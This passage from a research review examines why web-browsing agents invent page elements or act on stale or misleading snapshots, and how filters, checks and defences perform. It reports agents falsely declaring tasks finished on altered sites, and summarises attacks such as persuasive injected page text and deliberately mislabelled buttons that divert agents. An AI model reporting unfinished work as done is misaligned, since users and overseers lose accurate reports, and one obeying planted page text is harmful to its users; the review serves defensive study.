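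GPT-4o's own filter had lost the target in 14.4% of cases, but when Zhang, Chen and colleagues guaranteed that the target was on the list, the model's accuracy rose only from 80.65% to 82.83%. The steps on which the filter failed seem to have been hard for the model too.

The test is also easier than ordinary browsing. The developers first removed steps whose target was missing from the HTML. GPT-4o then wrote the step descriptions after seeing which element was correct, so their wording probably resembles the element's label. The developers then removed steps where the filter had excluded the target, so the fine-tuned model never trained on a list that lacked the correct element.

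When Prune4Web had to plan its own steps, its best version chose the right element in 49% to 58% of cases. In a small live test, using the keyword filter instead of a shortlist chosen by the model made no difference for GPT-4o but raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 26.3% to 31.6%. The paper describes 30 tasks, but these percentages fit 19 tasks better, which would make the gain a single task.

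Filtering can also make an agent worse. Let $r$ be the probability that the filter keeps the target, $q_k$ the model's accuracy when the target is one of $k$ candidates, and $q$ its accuracy with the full list. If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, filtering helps only when

$$r\,q_k > q, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r > \frac{q}{q_k}.$$

In *From Grounding to Planning*, Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o an overall task and asked it to choose the next element on pages from Mind2Web. It was right 47.37% of the time with the full list of elements and 63.72% of the time with 20 candidates that always included the target. By the formula above, a filter would have to keep the target in at least $0.4737/0.6372 \approx 74\%$ of cases to be worth using.

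One filter kept the correct element among the choices in 73% of cases, and the agent's accuracy was 47.94%, almost the same as without a filter. A weaker filter kept it in 54% of cases, and accuracy fell to 38.55%. The agent chose among real elements with both filters, so a count of invalid actions would not have shown this drop.

Given two candidates, one of them correct, GPT-4o chose the correct one in only 86% of cases. Mind2Web records a single correct element for each step, so some of the other choices might have worked too. Still, the result shows that an agent can make many mistakes without inventing an element.

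Shlomov and colleagues conclude that planning is the main weakness of web agents, whereas Aghzal, Stein and Yao conclude that it is execution, but they define these terms differently. Shlomov and colleagues count choosing the next element as planning. They use grounding to mean finding an element that the instruction already names, which their best agent did correctly 90.4% of the time. Aghzal, Stein and Yao count turning a subgoal into clicks as part of execution. Choosing "Buy again" when the task is to return an item could therefore be a planning failure under the first definition and an execution failure under the second.

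### An action for "not on this page"

Aghzal, Stein and Yao recommend letting the agent report uncertainty or a mismatch with the page, for example by asking for clarification or a new plan, instead of making it choose a concrete action at every step. A simple version would add "the element I need is not on this page" to the numbered list and have the agent name what it was looking for.

On the order page, the agent would choose this entry and write "Return item". If a filter had shortened the list, the software could first show the full one. It could then scroll, open menus or ask the planner for another route, and turn to the user if nothing worked. FAIL in Prune4Web is more drastic. It reports that the agent can't complete the task at all, and a missing button on one page is weak evidence of that.

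As with a validator's rejections, a log of these reports would show which missing elements the agent had expected.

The entry would help only if the model used it at the right time. The agent that ordered six MacBook Pros had a command for reporting an impossible task but did not use it. A model may also use the entry too often. When targets are rarely missing, false reports can outnumber correct ones, just as false refusals can. A false report would do little harm if the agent then checked the full list again, but it would do more if the agent gave up on the task.

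An experiment could settle whether the extra entry is worth including. Researchers would save about 1,000 page snapshots from self-hosted sites that they can reset, and make a second version of each with the target removed. One model would then choose an action for every snapshot in four formats: writing the target freely, doing so with a check that rejects invalid targets and lets it retry, picking a number from a list, and picking a number from a list with the extra entry.

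The researchers would run each action on a fresh copy of the site and compare the database before and after. An unrequested purchase or deletion would count as harmful, and an action that neither advanced the task nor changed anything important would count as harmless. Because they would test every format on the same pages, they could take each invalid action from the first format and see what replaced it in the others.

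If the invalid rate were again 34%, the 1,000 original snapshots would give about 340 invalid cases, enough to estimate the share that became harmful to within about five percentage points. The altered snapshots would show how often the model used the extra entry when the target was gone, and the original snapshots would show how often it used that entry by mistake. Full tasks on the same sites would show whether the reports led agents to take another route or only made them stop earlier.

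## Whether the page snapshot can be trusted

An agent that reports "the element I need is not on this page" has checked only the snapshot. If the software left the element out of the snapshot, the report is false even if the agent read the snapshot carefully. Limiting an agent to known elements, checking conditions around a click and training a model to notice absence all depend on the snapshot in the same way. A snapshot can be incomplete, out of date or wrongly labelled, and some site owners design pages to mislead.

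### What the snapshot leaves out

The accessibility tree takes many of its names from labels that developers write, and developers often leave these out. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Jitkajornwanich, 2026) counted missing labels among 17.4 million elements in two collections of Android screens. Of the elements that needed a description, 17.7% had one in Rico, from 2017, and 57.3% had one in AndroidControl, from 2024. Input controls had the lowest rates, at 2.2% and 27.2%. The collections cover different apps, so the difference doesn't show that labelling improved. Phone apps may also differ from websites.

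The recorded tasks also use labelled controls disproportionately. Among tappable graphics without text, those people used in the demonstrations were 9 percentage points more likely to have descriptions than the others on the same screens. An agent may therefore do better on these tasks than on the rest of the app.

A control can also have an uninformative name. *A11yLTLNav* (2026) lists problems for screen-reader users, including a consent banner announced only as "dialog" and a link named "read more" among twenty others. Element references would let an agent click any of these links, but wouldn't help it work out which one it needs.

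Some gaps come from how developers build controls. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites* describes a working button made from a plain `<div>`, a generic container, with styling and a script. Software that lists only standard controls would skip it. Developers can also change the accessibility tree directly, using the attribute aria-hidden to remove an element or aria-owns to move it under a different parent (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026, *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*). Other visible regions may appear in the tree only as placeholders or empty containers.

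Such gaps matter for security when software uses the tree to separate a site's own content from what strangers wrote. Seip and colleagues therefore hide all page content from their planning model and reveal only the parts that match a rule for trusted content. A gap in the tree then leaves the agent with less information but doesn't expose it to an attacker's text. In a test with one open model, this method let through no untrusted free text, whereas masking in the style of Nikolić and colleagues let through 44.1% of it.

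Canvas drawings have no elements to list, so Vardanyan uses a second model, a vision model, to find items in a screenshot and return them as extra lines, such as ref=5 "14 November". The main model can then click that reference like any other. But the line is based on the vision model's interpretation of the screenshot, and Vardanyan reports that such models often misplace small, crowded targets like calendar cells.

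The tree may also fail to show which element is on top, so an agent can try to click a button behind an open dialog. Some sites place a field's help text at the end of the page with nothing to connect it to the field, so the agent can read the text without knowing which field it belongs to.

The software then removes more to save tokens. Vardanyan's trimming reduced each snapshot from about 10,000 tokens to between 500 and 1,000 and cut the cost of a long task by 57%, but the agent needed 34% more tool calls, partly because it had to request missing parts again. An agent can request them only if it detects that something is missing. *Tactile* (2026), which describes an agent for desktop programs, warns that an element ranked low at one step may become relevant later.

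Trimming the tree doesn't always hurt an agent's performance. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) found that pruning it by fixed rules had only a small effect on Gemini 3 Flash's success on WebArena. Those rules removed redundant text, which is safer than having a model predict which elements the task will need.

### A reference used after the page has changed

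Even a complete snapshot describes the page only at the moment the software took it. The model then needs time to read and reason, and scripts keep running. Suppose an order page changes like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The software takes a snapshot that includes [10] button "Cancel". |
| 0–6 s | The model reads the snapshot and decides to click 10. |
| 3 s | A script redraws the panel, and a Delete button takes Cancel's place. |
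| 6 s | The software receives "click 10". |

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, treat this as a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, a term from operating systems. A program checks a file by name, someone puts another file under that name, and the program opens the new one. If $s_c$ is the page when the agent checks it, $s_u$ the page when the click arrives, and $\text{Bind}(a, s)$ the element or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$, the fault occurs when

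$$\text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

The effect of the click at six seconds depends on how the software matches the number to an element. If it renumbers the buttons, 10 may now mean Delete. If it stored a link to the original DOM node, it can return an error when that node is gone. Other software searches the live page for an element that resembles the original. The table compares the stored link with a search for the exact name.

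| What the script did | Stored link to the node | New search for "Cancel" |
|---|---|---|
| replaced Cancel with a new Delete button | returns an error | finds nothing and refuses |
| redrew the same Cancel button as a new node | returns an error, though the button is there | finds the button and clicks it |
| kept the node but changed its text to Delete | clicks Delete | finds nothing and refuses |
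| added a second Cancel button for another order | clicks the original | finds two and has to refuse or guess |
| kept the button but changed the order it cancels | clicks it | clicks it |

The problem in the third row is realistic because common web frameworks reuse nodes when they redraw a page. Vardanyan's version numbers would detect it only if the software raised the number whenever the page changed, not just when it took a new snapshot.

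Searching for a similar name finds a match more often than searching for the exact name, but it can select "Cancel subscription" instead of "Cancel order", much as Althoubi's looser matcher put some file edits in the wrong place. Returning an error requires a new snapshot and another call to the model, which is little extra work when the alternative might be a deletion. Searching again makes more sense when the name and role match exactly one element and the user can undo the action.

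Agents that click at coordinates have no such link to check. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an advert loads over part of the Forbes homepage after the agent has chosen where to click, so the click lands on the advert and opens the advertiser's page. If the agent uses an element reference instead, Playwright can detect that something covers the target and return an error.

A button can stay the same while the agent's reason for pressing it stops being true. For example, an agent may decide to buy a ticket because it costs less than the user's limit, but the price may rise before the agent presses Confirm. Checking the button again won't help unless the agent also checks the price. Some actions also have a time limit, such as entering a one-time code, and an agent that keeps retrying can lock the user out.

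Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents and found these faults across the group. Their remedy records changes to the DOM and layout while the model generates its next action. Just before the click, it checks for changes that could affect the click and, if it finds any, cancels the action and tells the user. This shortens the time in which a page change can go undetected from several seconds to about a tenth of a second.

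If relevant changes arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance of at least one during the unprotected periods of a 20-step task is

$$1 - e^{-20w/600},$$

where $w$ is the length of each period in seconds. That is about 15% for five seconds and 0.3% for a tenth of a second. Real changes cluster just after a page opens, which is often when the software takes its snapshot, so the risk is probably higher. It can't fall to zero, because browsers offer no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page, check it and act in a single step.

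### Labels that don't match the button

Developers can give a control a name for screen readers with ARIA, a set of HTML attributes that describe what is on a page. This name can differ from the text on the screen:

```html
<button aria-label="Save">Cancel</button>
```

A sighted visitor sees Cancel, but the accessibility tree contains a button named "Save".

Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, reports a test by the consultancy MERJ. The testers deliberately put misleading ARIA labels on two buttons, then told agents to save a document. One agent pressed Cancel first in all 25 of its runs. If the runs were independent, that result had less than a 5% chance of occurring unless the agent's true rate of pressing Cancel first on that page was at least $0.05^{1/25} \approx 89\%$.

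The result comes from one agent on one page with deliberately wrong labels, so it doesn't indicate how often agents meet mislabelled buttons. MERJ also has a commercial interest in persuading companies to test their sites with agents. Zecchini warns that the findings apply to particular versions, since a scenario that failed in December might pass months later.

Still, the test exposes a weakness in checks that read only the tree. The button was in the snapshot, so the click was grounded under the evidence-based definition. A precondition such as "the target's name is Save" would also have passed. Checking afterwards whether the document had saved could reveal the mistake, but the agent would already have pressed Cancel.

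Labels can also be wrong by accident, for instance when a developer changes a button's text but forgets to update its ARIA label. The site's owner may never find out, because an agent that fails doesn't report the problem. Zecchini points out that an agent retrying a form eleven times can look like one persistent visitor.

Site owners can check for mismatches automatically. In *Find Label in Name issues in every scan with Axe-core 4.14.0*, Fiers (2026) announced that Deque's accessibility checker now reports any control whose accessible name doesn't contain its visible label. An agent's software could make the same comparison before a click and take a screenshot when the two differ. The comparison wouldn't help with an icon that has no visible label, or with a button whose visible label and accessible name are both wrong.

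If site owners start writing labels for agents, some mismatches may be deliberate. Accessibility.build's *W3C's AI Era Paper* (2026) reports that a W3C discussion paper published in October warns against repurposing ARIA for agents and puts accessibility for people first. A label written to steer an agent would also mislead anyone using a screen reader.

### Pages designed to mislead

Dark patterns are designs that push people towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked option or a hard-to-find way to decline. *SusBench* (2025) adds nine types to 55 real consumer websites and tests agents on 313 tasks. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) reports that agents on another benchmark, TrickyArena, fell for individual dark patterns 41% of the time on average.

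Other deceptive content addresses the agent directly. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasive text with a link or button, placed in copies of six popular sites where ordinary users can edit. The text diverted agents in 25% of runs overall, ranging from 13% with GPT-5 to 43% with DeepSeek-R1. Buttons worked more than three times as often as links. It made very little difference whether the snapshot was HTML, an accessibility tree, a screenshot or a combination. Having the agent plan before it reads untrusted text limits such attacks, but it doesn't help when the site's own design works against the user.

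In Yang and colleagues' main example, a shop adds a warranty to the basket without asking. The agent's next step is to press Checkout, the right button for the task. The snapshot may even list the warranty correctly. Blocking the click would stop the whole purchase, but allowing it would buy a warranty the user didn't request.

Their defence, Veer, removes the warranty first. It works between the agent and the browser:

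1. It works out from the user's instruction what the agent may do. Nothing on the page can widen this permission.
2. It combines the current page with evidence from earlier steps and predicts what the proposed action would cause.
3. If the result is authorised, the action goes ahead. If it is uncertain, Veer gathers more evidence and judges again.
4. If the result is unauthorised, Veer writes down what caused it, what state would be safe, and what progress to keep. Here it would keep the product in the basket and remove the warranty.
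5. It plans all the necessary clicks before changing anything. Before each click it finds the target again on the live page, and afterwards it compares the effect with the plan.
6. Once the basket is right, the agent takes over again.

Yang and colleagues tested Veer on TrickyArena and on WebDecept, a set of deceptive shopping tasks. A task counts as safely completed if the agent finished it and no dark pattern succeeded. Each arrow runs from the result for an unprotected agent to the result for the same agent with Veer.

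| Test | Runs where a dark pattern succeeded | Tasks completed | Safely completed | Safely completed with the best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one pattern | 29.5 → 4.5% | 80.7 → 86.4% | 60.2 → 85.2% | 69.3% |
| TrickyArena, several patterns | 54.4 → 14.7% | 66.2 → 72.1% | 38.2 → 67.6% | 42.6% |
| WebDecept | 37.5 → 0.3% | 47.6 → 41.0% | 28.6 → 41.0% | 38.7% |

Veer's gains on TrickyArena are large. On WebDecept, it leads the best other defence by only about seven of 315 cases, though that defence let a dark pattern succeed in 38.1% of those cases. Veer also completed fewer WebDecept tasks than the unprotected agent, partly because 90 cases have no defined safe way to finish. On the other 225, Veer raised completion from 50.2% to 57.3%.

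When Yang and colleagues changed Veer to block unauthorised actions instead of repairing the page, safe completion on the single-pattern tasks fell from 85.2% to 50.0%. This was below the unprotected agent's 60.2%, because blocking left many tasks unfinished. Removing the step that plans the whole repair in advance had a smaller effect, lowering safe completion to 80.7%, or about four fewer of the 88 tasks.

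Veer can use only what the browser shows, not the shop's records. If the warranty disappeared from the displayed basket but the shop still charged for it, Veer would count the repair as a success.

### HTML, accessibility tree or screenshot

No format avoids all of these faults, but two recent comparisons show how much the choice affects agents' success.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,910 short tasks involving 97 kinds of web component, such as date pickers and sortable tables. A program checked the final state of each component. The agents used one of four interfaces: an accessibility tree plus a screenshot, a screenshot with numbered elements, a plain screenshot with clicks at coordinates, or Browser-Use, an open-source toolkit that supplies a screenshot and DOM information.

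| Model | Plain screenshot | Numbered screenshot | Tree and screenshot | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 87.1% | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1% | 74.7% | 79.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 73.5% | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% | 54.4% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 78.5% | 83.1% | 87.0% |

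Browser-Use did best with every model, but it allowed up to four actions per turn, or 80 per task, while the other setups allowed 20 per task. It did worst on dragging, averaging 29.7% against 72.1% for the tree and screenshot, because its actions on DOM elements can't reproduce a real drag.

The best format can depend on how cluttered the page is. On uncluttered pages, GPT-5.4 succeeded more often with a plain screenshot than with the tree (86.1% against 81.6%). With moderate clutter, it did better with the tree (82.3% against 72.6%). Averaged over the models, clutter lowered the success rate by 14.3 percentage points with plain screenshots and by only 0.2 with the tree. However, the test pages use well-known component libraries and probably have better labels than many real sites, which would favour the tree.

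*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with HTML on 330 ServiceNow tasks and varied how much some models could reason before answering.

| Model | Reasoning | Accessibility tree | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | high | 55.8% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | low | 49.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not varied | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16,384 tokens | 45.5% | 56.7% |
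| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 tokens | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| o3-mini | high | 39.7% | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | high | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | high | 46.4% | 27.6% |

The strongest models did much better with HTML than with the tree, especially when they could reason at length, while most of the weaker ones did worse. For GPT-5.1, HTML took about 57,000 tokens per step, against 6,700 for the tree. Adding a screenshot to the tree took far fewer tokens than switching to HTML and raised GPT-5.1's success rate by 4 to 7 points.

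The styling included in the HTML may explain the gains from HTML. It shows which elements lie on top of others, and the error messages show that clicks on covered elements became less common in the models Enomoto and colleagues examined. They didn't remove the styling to confirm this explanation. But gpt-oss-20b referred to nonexistent elements much more often when it had to read HTML, as did Gemini with its small reasoning budget, so a fuller snapshot can lead a weaker model to invent more elements. The results also come from only one site, ServiceNow, and most of Claude's gain came from tasks that filter lists.

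Both comparisons measured how often agents succeeded, not how often their snapshots were wrong. Combining formats also lets software compare them to spot a wrong snapshot, an advantage these scores don't capture. If the tree contains a button named "Save" but the screenshot shows the word "Cancel" in the same place, the agent has a reason to stop.

### What a check can verify

The formats all describe the same browser, so they can agree even when an action hasn't taken effect. One of Guan and colleagues' tasks is to filter a table of invoices by the payment status "Late". The filter takes effect only when the agent presses Apply, but a snapshot can show "Late" once the agent picks it from the menu. A check for that word would therefore pass too early. Failing to press a final Apply or Save button was the main cause of failure in 11.6% of the failed runs that Guan and colleagues classified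 with a program.

When an agent checks a third-party site to confirm that an address has changed, it learns only that the browser displayed the new address at that moment. Many sites display a change immediately and send it to the server in the background, so the new address can appear on the page even if the server later rejects it.

An agent can get better evidence by reloading the page, which usually makes the browser fetch the order's address from the shop again. It can also open the order from the order history, or look for a confirmation email if the user has given it access. These checks still depend on what the shop sends, but they are less likely to show a change that was made only in the browser. The agent can then tell the user exactly what it saw: "After I reloaded the page at 14:02, the order showed the new address."

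## Where the invention comes from, and whether stronger models stop

A model can read an accurate, up-to-date snapshot and still name a button that isn't in it. In a November 2026 case study, Aghzal and colleagues looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about seven billion parameters. Anyone can download this model, so the researchers could read and change the numbers it computes while choosing an action, which users of most commercial models can't do.

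### Actions that weren't on the list

The agent attempted 300 tasks from the Online-Mind2Web collection on live websites, with at most ten actions per task. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, a list of available actions, and up to three of the agent's earlier steps. The model had to write one short sentence of reasoning and then copy an action from the list, changing only the explanation and the text to type or option to select. An instruction in capital letters prohibited any other action.

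Of the 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. That is close to the 34.0% that Aghzal, Stein and Yao found when other small models had to write their actions in full.

Some of these errors may again be copying slips, since selectors on real sites can be long strings of styling names, such as "group/cta flex min-h-8 w-fit". Aghzal and colleagues don't report how many were, but they describe a different error as the most common, in which the model named a control that fit the intended action, such as Search, Explore or Find, but did not exist on the page. One invented target was "Search make, model, or keyword", a plausible label for the search box on a car dealer's site.

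To see how such a label forms, they used a method called the logit lens. A language model processes text in layers, 28 in this case, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a word. The logit lens converts the output of earlier layers too. When the model was about to invent an element, its later layers settled on general labels such as "Search", "Enter", "Find" and "Explore". At layer 24 the word was often the Chinese for "search", and the English word appeared only in later layers. When the model was about to choose a valid action, the same layers settled on words from the page.

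So the model seems to form a general idea of the control it needs and then write a typical name for it, instead of looking up what this page has.

### Predicting the error before the first word

At each position in the text, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from one activation $x$:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b.$$

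Aghzal and colleagues trained the probes, setting the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 from other tasks. A high score meant that the model's action would probably not be on the list.

At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning that it scored a random invalid action higher than a random valid one 80% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

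Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model may already be committed to the invention at that point. But the probe could instead be detecting something about the input that makes errors likely, such as a very long list of actions or a page without a search box. In that case, the probe could predict an error before the model is committed to it.

Steering is a stronger test, because it changes the activation and measures what happens to the output. The researchers moved the activation in the direction that the probe associates with valid actions:

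$$x' = x + \alpha \hat{v},$$

where $\hat{v}$ is that direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. They tried this at three points in the text, with two layers at each point and five strengths. The table shows the setting that corrected the most errors at each point. Where two settings tied, it shows the one that spoiled fewer valid actions.

| Where they steered | Errors corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
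|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the selector field | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| First word of the selector itself | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Start of the selector field, with a reformatted list | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The direction evidently has some influence on the choice. However, the 85.4% comes from a later point than the 0.80 prediction. By the start of the selector field, the model has already written a sentence of reasoning and the action type, such as "TYPE". Steering at the end of the prompt corrected fewer than half the errors, so much of the commitment may form while the model is writing.

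Steering was also much less effective at the first word of the selector than it had been slightly earlier, even though the probes there predicted errors well.

The samples are small. The percentages fit 35 corrections among 41 errors, which puts the true correction rate between about 72% and 93%. The reported rate is also the highest of 30 settings, so a repeat with new tasks would probably give a slightly lower one.

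A developer would also have to consider how often the agent invents elements in the first place. If a fraction $p$ of its actions is invalid, steering every action reduces the total only when

$$0.854\,p > 0.07\,(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.076.$$

Steering would cut the study's invalid-action rate from 32.6% to about 9.5%, but it would raise the 2.0% rate of an agent using numbered choices to about 7%. It would therefore be better to steer only when a probe raises an alarm. Even then, a corrected action is on the list but may still be wrong.

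The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use this method. Aghzal and colleagues replaced the original list, in the JSON data format, with a numbered list of the same selectors. The same push then corrected 58.1% of errors instead of 85.4%, and the probes became less accurate. Part of what the probes had learned was specific to the prompt's layout, so a developer who changed the agent's prompt would need to train and test them again.

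### Looking for the responsible part

If a small part of the model caused agents to invent page elements, engineers could repair that part. Each layer has attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes the information at each position. Earlier research on other tasks traced some hallucinations to feed-forward networks whose output outweighed that of the attention heads.

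Aghzal and colleagues first disturbed these parts of the model one at a time, during steps where it had chosen a valid action. Some disturbances produced invalid actions, but many of those were gibberish. For example, one turned a valid selector into "VA R-1000000000". Disturbing a part of the model can therefore cause errors without reproducing the one that needs explaining, where the model tries to use a plausible element, such as a search box, that isn't on the page.

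They then changed several parts of the model at once. The best combination tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward networks in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of errors and spoiled 2.4% of valid actions. When they also tripled the output of the heads in layer 27, the share of errors corrected fell to 5.9% and the share of valid actions spoiled rose to 27.6%. The computation that leads to an invention is probably spread over many parts of the model.

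Activation patching asks which part of the input matters. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise over one part of the input, and measure how the output changes.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy one saved activation back in. If the original output returns, that activation carried information the output needed.

The researchers applied this to cases in which the model had begun its selector with "Search".

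| Noise over | Probability of "Search" with noise | Most recovered by copying back one activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the selector field | 0.682 | 0.013 |
| Task description | 0.672 | 0.012 |
| List of actions | 0.325 | 0.360 |

Damaging the list made "Search" much less likely, so something in the list apparently encourages the model to invent it, rather than the model ignoring the list. The study doesn't identify what that is, but it could be the wording of a particular entry, the mix of links and buttons, or just the pattern of the notation.

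There are two reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The list of actions is usually much longer than a task description, so adding noise to it generally does more damage. The largest recovery also came from layer 27, the last one, where the output is nearly settled, so it is weak evidence of where the model made its choice.

A search for recognisable concepts inside the model did no better. Aghzal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, each meant to have a clear meaning. The ten features that differed most between valid and invalid actions were mostly linked to words with no obvious connection to the error. The tool had learned its features from ordinary text, so it may have none for a plan that doesn't fit the page.

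### Chat habits, familiar layouts, long inputs and old mistakes

The case study can't say why the model learned to behave this way, but its results count for and against several explanations.

Chat training is an obvious possible cause. Developers train chat models to give useful answers, which might lead a model to name a plausible button rather than give no answer. The prompt in the case study also offered no way to report that nothing on the list would help. HalluClear's training roughly halved hallucination rates in models of similar size, so training does affect the problem. But showing that chat training in particular causes it would require comparing a chat model with the same model before that training, and Aghzal and colleagues tested only the chat version.

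The model's knowledge of typical websites better explains what it invents. Search, Find and Explore are common controls, and the logit lens shows the general idea of searching before the exact English label. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a language model used to write benchmark tasks. The model proposed opening the flight search on Expedia and pressing Search without filling anything in. It knew what a flight search looks like but wrongly assumed what this one would do. The button exists, but the site returns an error because the departure and destination fields are empty.

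But general knowledge doesn't explain when the model invents an action, because the same model chose a listed action about two-thirds of the time. Aghzal and colleagues selected first steps where the agent had made a valid choice, deleted that choice from the list, and ran the model again. It produced an invalid action in 38% of cases and chose another listed action in the rest. They describe removing the action only from the list, so the page description may still have shown the element, and some of the 38% could be attempts to use an element the model had seen.

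Earlier mistakes can't explain the inventions at the first step of this experiment, because a first step has no history. In the steps that followed, the rate of invalid actions was 8.5 points lower than in the original runs, then 6.7 points lower, then 12.1 points higher. If each invention made the next more likely, one would expect a steady rise instead, but the two sets of runs are hard to compare because they soon reached different pages.

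History does matter when the agent reuses a selector. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same selector before. Noise over the list of actions didn't change its choice in those steps, because it could recover the selector from its history. If the element is no longer on the page, the reused selector is stale.

The effect of long inputs is harder to assess. Chung and colleagues split each of 56 web tasks into two halves, with the second depending on the first. For example, a user might ask for hotels near an airport and later for restaurants near "that airport". Between the halves, they inserted records of unrelated browsing to bring the agent's context to between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 completed 44.4% of tasks without the extra records and 2.7% with the longest context. For o4-mini, the success rate fell from 46.2% to 21.2%.

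The agents mostly ran out of steps, often while repeating an action that didn't work. Some continued the last unrelated task instead of their own, and in the worst case an agent believed it had finished because that unrelated task was complete. This is an assumed state that came from the long history. But Chung and colleagues didn't count invented elements. They also changed more than the length of the history, since the extra records described other tasks and the agent started the second half of its task on the wrong website.

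Enomoto and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that gpt-oss-20b invented more elements when given HTML than when given the shorter accessibility tree, although the two differ in content as well as length.

Familiar layouts seem to best explain which elements a model invents. It is still unclear why the model relies on them at one step and reads the list correctly at the next.

### High scores on ordinary pages

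Seven billion parameters is small for a language model in 2026, and the leading models complete far more tasks. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard, last updated in April 2026, lists success rates of 97.0% for an agent from the company Browser Use and 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The benchmark consists of the 300 live-website tasks from which the case study drew. In Princeton's runs of the same benchmark, the agent *SeeAct* completed 42.33% of the tasks with GPT-5, a model from August 2025.

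Part of that rise comes from differences in the agents and judges. Browser Use reported its own score, using a judge it had built. For Navigator, another agent on the leaderboard, human judges counted 78.7% of tasks as successes, while an automated judge counted 64.7%.

Even a reliable 97% wouldn't reveal how often an agent invents elements. Suppose a task takes ten steps, the agent invents an element at a fraction $q$ of them, and each invention ruins the task with probability $s$. If nothing else goes wrong, the success rate is

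$$(1 - qs)^{10}.$$

For this to equal 0.97, $qs$ has to be about 0.003. If every invention ruined the task, the agent could invent an element on only 0.3% of its steps. If just one invention in twenty ruined it, because the agent usually gets an error and tries something else, the rate could be 6%. Success rates rise both when agents invent less and when they recover better.

The same is true of OSWorld, which tests agents on a computer running Linux. The best score that Steel.dev listed in July was 85.4%, by Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI describes the benchmark's tasks as simple and realistic, and its successor, OSWorld 2.0, has longer ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with about 47% less time per task. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* scores each task only as a pass or a fail, and gives its leading model,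 Claude Opus 5, 44.33%. OpenAI's and Snorkel AI's figures may not be comparable, and neither counts unsupported assumptions.

In September, TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* covered a study by Decodo, a company whose business is web access. None of the 45 tools got the maximum of 20 points, and they averaged 0.43 out of 2 for transactions such as purchases. TechRadar presents this as a sign that agents often can't complete a purchase.

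Lagonsin (2026) explains in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* that Decodo first scored each tool on how clearly its maker documented a function, then tested selected claims. A low score can therefore simply mean that the documentation doesn't mention purchases. None of the ten categories covers invented elements or assumed states. The closest is whether the tool asks for confirmation before an irreversible action, which limits the damage from a false assumption. Of the 35 tools that documented multi-step tasks, 51% documented no such confirmation step.

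An article by Decodo in The Next Web attributes many failures to agents that never reliably saw the page, for example because of a CAPTCHA or a shifting layout. Decodo has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but even a stronger model can't read a page it never receives.

### What happens when the page misbehaves

An agent can get through an ordinary page on assumptions because such pages mostly behave as expected. Yin and colleagues tested agents without that help in BreakingWeb, running each of its 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once with a change that made the usual route fail. A click might do nothing, a button might be hidden, or the site might display "Saved" without saving. Each change had to leave some sign that an agent could detect, and a competent user had to be able to work around it with a few extra actions. A program then checked the site's stored data, regardless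 of what the agent had reported.

The table shows the six agents that read pages as text. The last column covers the runs on the altered sites in which the agent declared itself finished.

| Model | Passed, normal site | Passed, altered site | Declared finished but had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
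| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |

On average, the agents failed nearly half of the tasks they had solved on the normal site. People had much less trouble. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's pass rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on the first attempt, and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they immediately repeated the task.

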